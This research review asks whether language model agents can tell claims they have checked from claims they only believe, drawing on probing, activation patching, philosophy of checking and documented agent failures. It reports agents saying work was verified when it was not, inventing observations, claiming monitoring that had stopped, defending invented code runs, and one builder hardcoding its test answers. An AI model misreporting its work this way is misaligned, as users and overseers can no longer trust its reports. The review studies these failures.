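# Can language model agents tell what they have checked from what they only believe?

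## What separates a checked claim from a believed one

A language model agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, calling tools such as a web search or a code runner and reading what they return. As van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues explain in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), such an agent consists of the model and a harness, the ordinary program around it. The harness writes each prompt, runs the tools the model calls, tracks the state of the task, and loops through reasoning, acting and observing without a person steering it. The agent's trajectory is the full record of messages, tool calls and tool results from one task.

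Agents also report on their own work. An agent that writes "the tests pass" may have run the tests or may only expect them to pass, and the sentence reads the same either way. Researchers can study the difference by comparing reports with trajectories, or by testing whether the model's internal activity differs between the two cases. The second approach is harder, partly because several related properties are easy to mistake for whether the agent checked the claim.

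### One claim with five histories

Suppose an agent is updating a program that depends on a library, and it tells the user that version 3 of the library removed a function called `load_all`. The agent could have arrived at this claim in different ways.

| What the agent did | Is the claim true? | Confidence | Provenance | Verification status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searched the source code of versions 2 and 3 for the function | Yes | High | Tool result | Checked |
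| Recalled it and looked at nothing | Yes | Moderate | Model's weights | Unchecked |
| Recalled it and looked at nothing; in fact the function survives until version 4 | No | High | Model's weights | Unchecked |
| Recalled it, then ran a test suite that never calls the function | Yes | High | Model's weights | Unchecked, despite a test |
| Repeated it from the user's message | Yes | High | Text in the context | Unchecked |

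Provenance means where a claim came from: the model's weights, a document, a tool result, or the model's own earlier text. Verification status means whether the agent checked the claim, by an act that bears on it, before asserting it. None of the other columns determines verification status. A claim recalled without checking can be true by luck, or it can be outdated and false even when the model is very confident in it. Provenance is the closest guide, since tool results often come from checks, but a sentence the user pasted in also comes from outside the model, and nobody has tested it. A detector trained to tell true statements from false ones therefore measures the "true" column rather than verification status, whatever the detector is called.

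### What counts as a check

The row with the test suite is awkward because the agent did run something, and it passed. The philosopher Guido Melchior's account of checking, in *Précis on Knowing and Checking* (2022), explains what went wrong. On his view, a person checks that something is true when they use a suitable method with the intention of finding out, and the method accurately indicates that the thing is true. To be suitable, a method mostly needs to be sensitive, meaning that it would not indicate that the claim is true if the claim were false. This rules out random methods, methods that always give the wrong result, and what Melchior calls monotonous methods, which give the same result whatever the facts are. The test suite is monotonous with respect to `load_all` because it passes whether or not the function is still there.

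In *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests*, Mayo (2025) gives a graded version of this idea for scientific evidence. Data support a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis has passed a test that probably would have shown it to be false if it were. Grading also suits software well, since a test suite that exercises half of a program still checks the program, but not severely.

A workable definition for agents is that a check is an act whose result could have shown the claim to be false. This keeps Melchior's sensitivity condition and drops his other two, intention and accuracy. I drop intention because people disagree about whether a model intends anything, and the definition should not depend on settling that dispute. I drop accuracy because a user mostly wants to know whether the agent looked, and a claim can pass a genuine check and still be false.

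Checks are also relative to alternatives. Melchior distinguishes checking that a claim is true from checking that it, rather than a particular alternative, is true. Searching only the version 3 source could show that `load_all` is still present, but it can't distinguish "version 3 dropped it" from "version 2 had already dropped it", so the agent in the first row searched both versions. Rereading one's own conclusions does not help much. Melchior argues that consulting only the premises of an inference, without going back to their sources, is trivially insensitive, and an agent that rereads its earlier summary seems to be in the same position.

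Melchior holds that sensitivity is necessary for checking but plausibly not for knowing. An agent may therefore know from its weights that Paris is the capital of France without having checked, and it can say so without fault as long as it doesn't claim to have verified it.

### Why the record complicates the question

At each step, the harness usually gives the model the trajectory so far, including past tool calls and their results, as plain text. As Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the model predicts the next token entirely from the final layer's vector at the last position. When the agent writes "verified", information about an earlier test run may therefore have reached the vector used to predict that word. But a person could find the same information by reading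 the trajectory.

A checking signal, as the term is used here, is a hypothetical internal state that tracks whether an agent has verified a claim. Such a state would be interesting if it held information missing from the transcript or if it determined what the agent says. Otherwise it would only duplicate the transcript. It could hold missing information after the harness has cut old messages, for instance, or when the transcript shows that a test ran but doesn't make clear whether the test was relevant to the claim.

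Suppose an agent writes "I verified this" about a claim it never checked, as agents sometimes do. There are at least three possible explanations:

- No checking signal exists, and the phrase appears because reports of finished work tend to contain it.
- A checking signal exists but plays no part in producing the report.
- A checking signal exists and does influence the report, but something else, such as a trained tendency to report success, overrides it.

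The right repair depends on why a model reports unchecked claims as checked. If it has no signal of what it has checked, it needs a better record, or an outside program that compares its reports with its tool calls. If it has a signal but doesn't use it when reporting, training might connect the two. If a habit of reporting success overrides the signal, that habit needs to change.

The idle signal has close analogues. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), researchers disturbed a model's activations while it processed a short list of sentences, then asked it where the disturbance was. An outside classifier could recover the location even when the model's answer was wrong. The disturbances were artificial, so the setting is quite different from ordinary computation. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) uses a more natural task, in which a model answers yes or no to whether one thing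 causes another, and to the same question reversed. The model's internal states encode the causal direction, but its answers fail to express it.

An agent can in principle override a signal that is working correctly and give a false report. Herrmann and Levinstein explain why in the case of belief. A system's output depends on more than its beliefs, so true beliefs help a system that aims to deceive as well as one that aims to inform.

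### Reading an internal state

The usual tool for finding such states is a small classifier called a probe, which *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes as learning to predict some property from a model's representations. The experimenter runs the model on many labeled examples, saves the vector of activations at one layer and position for each, and trains the probe to predict the labels from those vectors. A linear probe, the common kind, learns one weight per dimension and turns the weighted sum of the activations into a score. The experimenter then uses the probe to score examples it was not trained on.

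A probe can score well without detecting the property it is meant to detect. One way is by memorizing words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard remedy, a control task with random labels, where a high score shows that the probe has the capacity to memorize. A probe may also pick up a property that only correlates with the intended one. Herrmann and Levinstein retested truth probes whose original data contained no negated sentences. When negations were added, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Many properties correlate with verification status, including the presence of the word "passed".

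The studies in this area score probes and confidence ratings with a few standard measures, and a toy example shows how they differ. Let an agent make six claims:

| Confidence | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Checked? | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Pair each correct claim with each incorrect one, which makes nine pairs. In eight the correct claim has the higher confidence; these are concordant. In one, 60% against 70%, the order is reversed, and the pair is discordant. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case outranks a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Here it is 8/9, or 0.89, where 0.5 would be guessing and 1 perfect. Gamma, long the favorite of memory researchers, uses the same pairs:

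$$\gamma = \frac{C - D}{C + D} = \frac{8 - 1}{8 + 1} \approx 0.78$$

where $C$ counts the concordant pairs and $D$ the discordant ones. It runs from -1 to 1, and without ties it is just the AUROC stretched onto that scale ($2 \times 0.89 - 1$).

The equivalence between gamma and AUROC breaks when there are ties. If the 60% claim is raised to 70%, the discordant pair becomes a tie, which gamma ignores, so gamma jumps to a perfect 1 while the AUROC rises only to 0.94. *New improved gamma* (Higham and Higham, 2018) shows the same distortion in a set of 50 memory judgments, where gamma is 0.904 when the judgments are sorted into ten confidence bins and 0.932 when they are sorted into two.

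Calibration is a separate property, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. The agent's average confidence is 65% and half its claims are correct, so it is overconfident by 15 points. Subtracting 15 points from every rating would correct the average without changing the ranking, so gamma and the AUROC would stay the same. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and rates every correct answer 90% and every error 80%. This person separates right from wrong very well but is badly calibrated. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures, including gamma and a version of the AUROC, and found that many shift strongly with performance on the underlying task, so comparisons between people or models of different ability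 need some caution.

The same confidence ratings rank the checked claim above the unchecked one in only four of the nine pairs, for an AUROC of 0.44. An agent can therefore be good at telling which of its claims are right without being able to tell which ones it has checked.

### Changing an internal state

A probe shows that information is present in the activations. To learn whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the main technique. Researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one chosen activation with the saved one. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", that activation carries some information about which landmark the prompt names. They repeat this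 for other layers and positions. Swapping an activation is more precise than deleting it because the prompts differ only in the landmark, so the swap traces only the effect of that difference.

Copying activations from a run that shows a behavior into one that lacks it tests whether they are sufficient to produce the behavior, and copying in the other direction tests whether they are necessary. An unchanged output does not necessarily mean that the relevant information lies elsewhere, though *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts, reads it as a sign of this. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that if two components must both be right, restoring only one does nothing, and if either one suffices, breaking only one does nothing. The second case is a concern for agents because a model might be able to draw on either a checking signal or the written record, and disabling the signal would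 then leave its reports unchanged. In an idealized setting, *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) finds that, within one class of possible interactions, patching a single site at a time misses 30% of the dimensions when two sites are involved and 71.4% when five are.

A probe can detect information that has little effect on a model's answers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, by breaking the model's activations into some 16,000 features. It ranked the features by how heavily the probe weighs them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer is to them. The tops of the two lists overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features near the top of both lists flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe favored and 1% for random ones.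 In repeat runs, the first two figures were closer, at roughly 10% and 6%. The features that only the probe favored therefore had a weak effect on the answers, though still well above that of random features.

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, found a wider gap in the Pythia models, which have public snapshots from throughout training. Probes read the target variable almost perfectly from the first snapshot on, with an AUROC of at least 0.99, while the largest model's own answers at that first snapshot were near chance, at 0.52. In 43 of 48 combinations of model and snapshot, pushing the activations along the probe's direction had no more effect than pushing them in random directions. The push was deliberately simple and applied at a single site, so a more elaborate intervention might have worked. Still, even a near-perfect probe evidently supports very few conclusions by itself.

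### What a checking signal would have to do

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal state belief-like, each a matter of degree. Accuracy means that what a probe decodes from the state is mostly true on questions where the model should have true beliefs. Coherence means that what the probe decodes stays consistent under rewording and respects logic, so that strong belief in a sentence goes with strong disbelief in its negation. Uniformity means that the same decoding method works across subjects. Use requires that the model rely on the state as one relies on a belief when it determines its output.

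The same standards apply to checking, with some changes. To be accurate, an internal state must differ depending on whether the agent has checked a claim, even when the claim's truth and the agent's confidence are the same. For example, it must distinguish the agent that searched the source code from the one that ran the irrelevant tests. To be uniform, it must make this distinction for code, documents and arithmetic.

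Coherence changes the most, because someone who believes a claim should also believe what plainly follows from it, but a check on a claim need not be a check on its consequences. For example, if the tests passed, then the test runner did not print "passed" over a failure. An agent can check that the tests passed by reading the runner's output, but reading the output can't check whether the runner reported the result correctly. A state that extended from each claim to everything it entails would look more like belief.

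If an agent uses an internal state to track whether it has checked a claim, altering that state should change whether the agent says it verified the claim, without changing the claim itself. If the agent also drops the claim or starts to hedge, the state probably tracks confidence instead.

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether belief-like states must be stable from one moment to the next, but a checking signal has to last from the check to the report, which may come many steps later. It also has to lapse when the thing that was checked changes. If an agent runs the tests and then edits the code, it has not checked the code it hands over.

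A probe for checking should meet a requirement beyond the four standards, because a transcript often shows which tools the agent called, whereas a prompt doesn't usually label which of its sentences are true. The probe should therefore identify checked claims more accurately than a reader who has only the transcript, or predict the agent's reports better than the transcript does. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss a further condition, from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, that a representation must be capable of misrepresenting. They set it aside as redundant for truth, but it seems worth keeping for checking. A state distinct from the record could mark a claim as checked when the agent never tested it. Such disagreements are the cases to look for, because the agent's report can then match the record or the state but not both.

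## Agents that report checks they did not make

In many documented cases, an agent's report does not match its trajectory. Some of the most detailed come from Anthropic, whose staff use each new Claude model in their own work before its release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a document about the model's testing, describes several occasions when the model fell short of what a competent researcher would have done. On one occasion, it vouched for a claim that nobody had checked.

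### "I verified this myself"

A researcher asked Claude to load a dataset of conversations and build a way to view them. A colleague had written in the dataset's README that the conversations came from Claude Haiku 4.5, another Claude model. The researcher suspected this was wrong.

At first Claude repeated the README. When the researcher asked whether the data might involve other models, Claude said no, and pointed out that the folder held a single data file rather than one for each model. When the researcher then asked whether it was sure, Claude answered that it was not independently sure. Its only source was one line of the README, which it had used to fill in the "model" column of its table. This answer correctly described where the claim came from and whether Claude had checked it.

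Next the researcher suggested sending a subagent, a separate instance of Claude that does one subtask and reports back, to look into the run that had produced the data. The subagent reported that it could not confirm the model from the run's identifier, and guessed Claude Opus 4.7. In its reasoning, Claude then planned to "spot-verify the two load-bearing facts" before rewriting anything: what a codename stood for, and whether the run matched the dataset. Claude checked the codename and the text of the subagent's report, but not whether the subagent had resolved the dataset's run identifier. It told the researcher that Opus 4.7 had generated the conversations, added "I verified this myself", and left out the subagent's caveat. The researcher finally asked the colleague who had made the dataset, and learned that the model was Haiku 4.5.

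Claude had run a check of sorts, since the codename could have turned out to mean something else. But the codename meant the same thing whichever model had written the conversations, so looking it up, like running the test suite that never calls `load_all`, would have given the same result whether the claim was true or false. Claude's plan did include a check that would have mattered, and that may have contributed to the error. The context now held a plan to verify two facts, followed by some successful verification, and a reader who skimmed it could easily assume the whole plan had been carried out. The answer Claude reported as verified was wrong, although its unchecked answer was right.

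In a longer case from the same document, a user asked Claude to "babysit" some pull requests (proposed code changes waiting to be merged) and fix any failures in their automated tests. Over more than a thousand turns, Claude kept reporting that it was babysitting. Sometimes no monitoring process existed, and sometimes Claude had started one that exited after a single exchange. Claude later explained that it had treated "agent spawned" as "agent watching". For a while the process ran but queried the wrong interface, so failed tests looked as if they were still pending. Claude wrote itself a rule about this in its memory files, then broke it several times. Near the end, the user asked whether it was actually babysitting, and Claude said no. The timer meant to wake it had lapsed several turns earlier, when the conversation moved to another subject, but Claude had kept writing "running" in its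 recaps.

A checking signal would have to stop when the thing it tracks changes, and these recaps didn't. Each recap was also text that the next one could copy, so the word "running" could persist with no evidence for it. A guess can come to be presented as settled in a similar way. In one case, Claude was adding a language indicator to an app's dictation feature and left out one part of the app because it assumed, without checking, that this part had no language picker. Its summary of the work then presented the omission as a design decision that the user could revisit. When the user asked why it had skipped that part, Claude read the code and found that dictation there did use a language.

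Anthropic's staff flagged these cases by hand in a sample of about 5,600 sessions. The company chose them to illustrate the model's shortcomings, so they show what can happen but not how often.

### Anthropic's count of 886 sessions

Less than two weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, reported problems found in 886 day-to-day uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5. The most common problem, with 41 cases, was stating unverified guesses as fact. In another 16 cases the model reported work as done or verified when it was not, and in 3 it invented details that it had never observed.

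In the example of an unverified guess, Claude was supposed to monitor a production release. It reported no sign of errors, but it had searched for only one error name, while about 77,000 errors occurred under other names. When it later investigated the incident, it undercounted the errors by a factor of 20. It also blamed the release for an alert that had fired about three and a half minutes before the release went live, repeating a subagent's claim without comparing the times. Claude's original search did check whether one particular error had occurred, but it was a very weak check of whether the release was healthy.

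In the example of work wrongly reported as verified, Claude rebuilt a workflow for revenue reports and told the user that it was "verified end-to-end". Claude had validated the workflow's structure, simulated its permissions and checked the types in the code, but had not run anything. The user immediately ran the workflow and got an error. Claude then conceded that it had relied on offline checks and that a real run would have caught the failure.

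In the example of an invented detail, Claude was helping a user look for security problems in a system that stores credentials. It suspected that two credentials with the same name might collide and created a test session to find out, but did nothing in it. Its written findings still said that the system's choice between the two was "indeterminate" and that one customer's requests might go out with another customer's credentials. When the user asked whether there was any proof, the session turned out to be empty, and Claude wrote that its wording implied an observation when "we never looked".

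Anthropic found these cases by having Claude read the transcripts with two prompts, one for problems that were unambiguous and seemed fixable, and one for mistakes that a competent employee would not make. The flagged problems were then grouped into clusters, and the numbers are the sizes of those clusters, so 16 out of 886 is not a 2% error rate. Calculating a rate would require the number of times the model said it had verified something, and a session can contain dozens of such statements or none. The prompts were also aimed at glaring problems, and Anthropic gives no estimate of how many problems Claude missed. False claims of verification are easy to miss because they usually look like true ones until something exposes them. In all three examples, either a user's objection or a failure of the work itself exposed the false claim. The revenue workflow session might well have passed as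 a success if nobody had run the workflow that day.

There has been some sign of improvement since then, but there are no new counts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that in automated behavioral tests the model falsely claims to have completed tasks less often than earlier models. It also reports that in real use inside the company, the model "often states easy-to-check guesses as facts", exaggerates how complete its work is, and fails to verify important claims. These findings are consistent if false claims of completion have become less common but are still not rare.

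### Work reports in public software projects

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring how often agents make unfaithful claims about their work. It found at least one such claim in 162 of 435 work reports (37%), and three or more in 57. The reports came from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents on public projects, logged with the developers' consent. The researchers drew 500 sessions at random, took one complete work report from each session that had one, and removed reports that were outside the study's scope or that they could not classify. One author compared the claims in each report with the conversation and tool records before it, and another reviewed the results.

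A claim counted as unfaithful only if it conflicted with the records or went identifiably beyond what they established. The lack of a test was not enough by itself, so an agent could assert something it had never tested without adding to the 162. An agent that ran a test and misreported the result did add to it. The 37% therefore measures how often reports depart from the record, which partly overlaps with whether agents checked what they assert.

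To examine what goes wrong, the same researchers built a second collection from 1,221 passages that an earlier study had labeled as inaccurate self-reports. They kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem, and could classify 339 of these claims. Some claims fit more than one category, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

| Problem | Share | Example |
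|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | An agent tested a plugin's startup against a mock client and reported that the plugin should start normally; the user's next attempt hung |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent filtered a code checker's output down to a summary line and reported "All clean"; a later run found a formatting error |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for a silent playback without having isolated it as the cause |
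| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported that its fix was live and healthy, but the health result belonged to the previous version |

Agents in this collection rarely invented an action. They misstated what they did or when in only 13 of the 339 claims, about 4%. Far more often, the agent did something real and then overstated the result. In one case, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to a different repository from the one the user's pull request tracked. In 56 claims, or 16.5%, the agent treated an intermediate step or a limited test as proof that the finished feature worked.

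In many of these cases the agent had run some test, but its report was still wrong. To help, a signal would need to show what the test checked as well as whether one was run. The proportions may be unreliable because the collection includes only problems that a user noticed and an agent conceded. Users notice a broken feature as soon as they open it, but if the code happens to work, they may not notice that the agent never ran the tests, so invented checks may well be more common than 4%.

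Yang and colleagues also built a detector, FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read a report together with the trajectory before it. It lists the checkable claims and compares each one with the records, guided by the categories in the table. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. On 2,356 claims from 409 of the annotated reports, FaithDetector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The baseline caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The study's main score, macro-F1, combines these two rates into one score for unfaithful claims, does the same for faithful claims, and averages the two scores. FaithDetector reached 93.06% and the baseline 80.42%.

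A probe should do better than a reader who has only the transcript, and a good reader of transcripts already finds most unfaithful claims. The researchers warn that their annotations and FaithDetector may share some errors, so the true figure could be lower. In one case where the two disagreed, an agent reported that installing some packages had created a certain file. The file had not existed before, the installation had succeeded, and installing normally creates that file, so the annotators accepted the claim. FaithDetector flagged it because the agent never checked whether the file was there. The annotators were judging whether the record supported the claim, while FaithDetector in effect tested whether the agent had checked it.

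### Real checks that reveal little

In another benchmark, coding agents build other agents for jobs such as translating scientific PDFs. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSWE*, compared the builders' final reports with the builders' own records. The records contradicted claims of completion in 6 of 42 reports on agents built from scratch and 3 of 19 reports on attempts to improve an existing agent. The combined rate, about 15%, is well below the 37% in SWE-chat, but this count includes only reports that the records contradicted, not those that merely claimed more than the records showed. All nine contradicted reports claimed completion, and no report of partial failure conflicted with the records, so the errors seem to lean toward overstating success. Part of this asymmetry could arise because an agent that reports partial failure claims less, which leaves less for the records to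 contradict.

Even an accurate report of a good test result can mislead. The builders could test their agents on a couple of example cases. Eleven of the agents built from scratch scored at least 90 out of 100 on those examples at the end of development, but averaged 9.9 on new cases from the same assignments. One builder had written the answers to its two examples directly into the code.

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well an agent's own tests predict whether its code works. Ten coding agents developed 73 software features in stages, building on their own earlier code without being told whether earlier stages had worked. The researchers ran hidden tests after every stage. In 73.8% of stages, the agent's own tests were passing when it stopped. Of those stages, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests of the new behavior, compared with 50.4% of all stages, so knowing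 that an agent's own tests passed barely helps predict whether the new behavior works.

By a rough estimate from the same figures, the agents' tests passed in about 77% of the stages where the new behavior was right and about 70% of those where it was wrong, so a pass was only weak evidence that the code was right. The tests were often poor because the agent had misunderstood the task. In 34 of 60 examined stages where the agent had tested every requirement and passed but the hidden tests failed, the agent's instructions explicitly stated the first expectation that the code failed to meet. The agent had apparently misread the instructions and then tested its code against its own reading. In such cases the agent has checked that its tests pass, but by Mayo's graded standard it has tested only very weakly whether the feature works.

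Agents made a clearer kind of unchecked claim when tests failed. They stopped with their own tests failing in 367 stages, and in 321 of these they said that the failure was unrelated to their changes or had been there before. They could easily have checked this by running the same test on the code as it stood at the start of the stage, but they did so in 23 of the 321. Their explanations may often have been correct, since 45% of the stages that ended with failing tests passed the hidden tests, but in most cases the agent lacked the evidence to know.

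Agents also missed errors in their own earlier work, failing to notice the earlier failure in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one. Three language models labeled each trajectory by vote, and a human who independently labeled 60 such stages agreed with them on 56. Agents noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them, so the usual obstacle was noticing the error.

### When checking does not inform the claim

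The software studies mostly concern claims that go further than the evidence behind them. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examines claims that contradict evidence the agent had already read. The study covers 2,583 emails between agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. The simulator logs every event, so a program could compare the factual claims in the emails with what had happened.

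Only 20.5% of emails containing a claim that one of the agent's tools could settle were sent immediately after a check of at least one such claim. Of the claims made directly after a relevant check, 44% were false, compared with 29% of other claims. This difference was indistinguishable from chance after adjusting for the type of claim and the model, so checking probably did not make claims worse. But there was no sign that it prevented errors, perhaps because agents tend to look things up in complicated situations where mistakes are likely anyway.

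The most telling false claims are the 137 about past payments. The agent could have checked every one with a banking tool that lists recent transactions. It had read this ledger within the preceding simulated day in 73% of cases, and at some earlier point in all of them. This report's definition of a check leaves out intention, so many of these agents had arguably made the relevant check and still asserted something false. A more lenient reading is that an agent opened the ledger to see its balance and paid no attention to individual payments, or that the ledger changed between the reading and the email. Either way, an agent's recent look at the right source is poor evidence that its next claim agrees with that source.

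False claims about transfers of goods were different, because no tool recorded past transfers. Agents looked at their current inventory immediately before 51% of the false transfer claims and 16% of the true ones, although current inventory cannot show whether a particular transfer took place. The researchers could not tell whether the agents misread current stock as evidence about the past, or were unsure and looked for an answer without finding one. A user who saw only that a tool call came before the claim would think the false claims were better supported than the true ones.

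These agents were competitors, and some may have meant to mislead. The researchers had a language model read summaries of the agents' reasoning. Among 131 emails with false factual claims, it found none in which the reasoning confirmed an intention to deceive. Two other models, using the same procedure, found 4 such emails out of 127 and 5 out of 105. This is only moderate evidence against deliberate lying as the main cause, because the summaries may omit parts of the full reasoning.

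### Which explanation fits

In April 2025, the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code for the user, though in the tests it had no tool for running code. When users questioned these claims, the model tended to defend them with invented details. Halstead and Westover describe similar behavior in o3-mini, a smaller model from the same family. They gave it tasks beyond its abilities, such as following every step of some code exactly to work out the result, and it sometimes claimed to have done so. They argue that its written reasoning frequently reveals intentional deception.

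The evidence so far is behavioral, so it can make each of the three explanations more or less plausible but can't show which is right. The agent may report checks merely out of verbal habit, it may have a signal for whether it made a check that doesn't affect its reports, or something else may override that signal.

Verbal habit fits the babysitting recaps very well, since the same phrase kept appearing after the process behind it had stopped. But habit can't explain everything, because reports evidently depend on the record to some extent. In SWE-chat, annotators found no unfaithful claim in 273 of the 435 reports, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered accurately when the researcher asked how it knew that the dataset came from Haiku. A model could do this by reading its context as it writes, without any separate signal, so the simplest account is that agents consult the record unevenly and fill the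 gaps with whatever a good report usually contains.

An idle signal is harder to assess from outside. The false payment claims may be an example, because the agents made them with the right information in context. But Li and colleagues recorded tool calls and text, not activations. The agents may have had an internal signal against those claims that did not affect the email, or the ledger entries may have produced no such signal.

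There is more evidence for some pressure toward reporting success. In AgentSWE, every contradicted report erred in that direction. In the dataset case, Claude named the check it needed in its reasoning, but its answer to the researcher claimed more than it had done. o3-mini's reasoning apparently showed that it had not done what it reported. The model overrode that reasoning in its report, but the reasoning was text it had written and could read back, so the case doesn't require a checking signal beyond the record.

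All three explanations also start from whether the agent checked, but many of these failures concern what a check covered. In most of the admitted SWE-chat cases and many of the FeatureArc stages, the agent had done real work or run real tests, then drew a conclusion that these didn't support. An agent with a perfect internal record of its tests could make the same mistake. To prevent such reports, a checking signal, if one exists, would have to connect a particular check with a particular claim, not just record that a check happened.

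### What an admission shows

When users ask directly, agents often concede that they did not check ("We never looked"), and sometimes identify precisely what they did instead. Such an admission does not necessarily mean that the agent knew this all along and had a signal that it failed to use until someone pressed it.

But the agent could reach the same admission by rereading the record. In the credentials case, the evidence was an empty test session, which anyone with access to the session could have seen. In the dictation case, Claude said it was working from an assumption, then searched the code, and only then said it had been wrong. FaithDetector catches most unfaithful claims by reading only the report and the trajectory, without access to the internal states of the model that wrote the report. The user's question may simply prompt the agent to do the reading it skipped while writing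 the report.

An agent may also withdraw a true claim because the user seems to doubt it. In the dataset incident, Claude switched its answer to Opus 4.7 after a user's doubts and a subagent's guess. It told the researcher "I was wrong" and said that the model column in its table was wrong too, although both its original answer and the column had been right. It used the same language to admit real mistakes. Transluce saw the opposite tendency in o3, which defended actions it had never taken. How a model responds to a challenge seems to depend a good deal on the model, and neither giving in nor holding firm reliably shows whether it checked.

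These studies also do not show how often agents admit to unchecked claims. Yang and colleagues' collection of 339 claims includes only cases that ended in an admission, and Anthropic selected its examples. A fair test would also challenge claims the agent had checked, using the same words, and count how often it wrongly backed down. If it backed down equally often on checked and unchecked claims, its admissions would not help identify which claims it had checked. If it stood by the checked claims more often, that would be evidence that it can tell the two apart, though it might do so by relying on the record of its actions.

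Developers can also train models to admit faults before anyone challenges them. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) introduces an early method that trains models to report when they have broken instructions or taken unintended shortcuts. These reports could be valuable to users however the model produces them. A model trained this way might learn to draw on a signal it already had or to reread its own transcript more critically, and its confessions could look the same from the outside in either case.

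## How people tell what they did from what they imagined

People misreport their own actions too. Someone on the way to work may be unsure whether they locked the front door or only thought about it. Reality monitoring means telling memories of what one perceived or did from memories of what one only imagined. The psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye gave an account of how people do this in *Reality Monitoring* (1981). *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) extended the account to any judgment about where a memory came from, such as whether one heard a story on the radio or read it in a newspaper.

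The central claim is that people infer a memory's source from its qualities, usually quickly and without noticing, because memories carry no label naming their source. If that is right, people tell what they did from what they imagined without a dedicated checking signal, and their mistakes should follow from the qualities they rely on.

### Inferring whether the door is locked

According to *Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017), the cues that help people tell memories of real events from imagined ones include sensory detail, time and place, meaning and emotion, and traces of mental operations such as reasoning. On average, memories of perceived events have more sensory and contextual detail, while memories of imagined events have more traces of the effort of producing them. But the memory of a vivid daydream can resemble a perception more than the memory of a hurried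 glance does.

Suppose a person on a train tries to remember locking the door and pictures turning the key. If the image includes the stiffness of the lock and the sound of the bolt, the person is more likely to have done it. Details specific to this morning, such as rain on the step and a parcel under one arm, would tie the image to today. But the person may also recall thinking "I must lock the door" while looking for their shoes, which suggests that the image came from planning to lock it.

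Johnson and Raye proposed that people either weigh such cues together or compare the memory with earlier ones of the same kind. A toy version of the weighing is

$$E = P + C - O$$

where $P$ is perceptual detail, $C$ is context and $O$ is traces of mental operations, each from 0 to 10. The person concludes that they locked the door if $E$ is above 5. With $P = 5$, $C = 3$ and $O = 4$, the total is 4, so they conclude that they only meant to. If they now picture turning the key several times, $P$ might rise to 8 and the total to 7, and they conclude that they locked it. They have learned nothing new about the door. Remembering the picturing itself would raise $O$ and might prevent the error, but people don't always remember it.

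How much evidence a person requires matters as well as the cues. Someone who accepts a little sensory detail as proof will often mistake imagined events for real ones, and someone who requires a lot will doubt things they did.

People can also reason more slowly about a memory, using what else they know. Garrison and colleagues mention a train ticket, which can make someone more confident that a journey they remember took place. The person on the train might notice that the key is in the pocket where they put it only after locking up. An agent consulting its trajectory is similar, since it also uses evidence from outside the memory in question.

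People can also misjudge when they did a routine action. Someone who remembers the sound of the bolt as they locked the door may be accurately remembering yesterday. They are correct that they locked it and didn't just imagine doing so, but they have the wrong day. An agent that ran its tests before its last edit is in a similar position, because it did run them, but not on the current code.

### Evidence that people infer the source

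Some errors are hard to explain if memories are stored with a label such as "imagined". In one experiment that Garrison and colleagues describe, people heard some words from a speaker and imagined others. They were more likely to claim later that they had heard an imagined word if they had imagined it in the speaker's voice instead of their own. The choice of voice should not change a label, so this result fits better with the idea that people use a memory's sensory detail to judge whether they heard or imagined a word.

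Timing gives weaker support to the view that people infer where a memory came from. When people have to answer at a set moment, they can tell that an item is familiar before they can tell whether they saw it or imagined it. This delay could arise because the inference needs extra information, but a source label stored with the memory would produce the same delay if it took longer to read.

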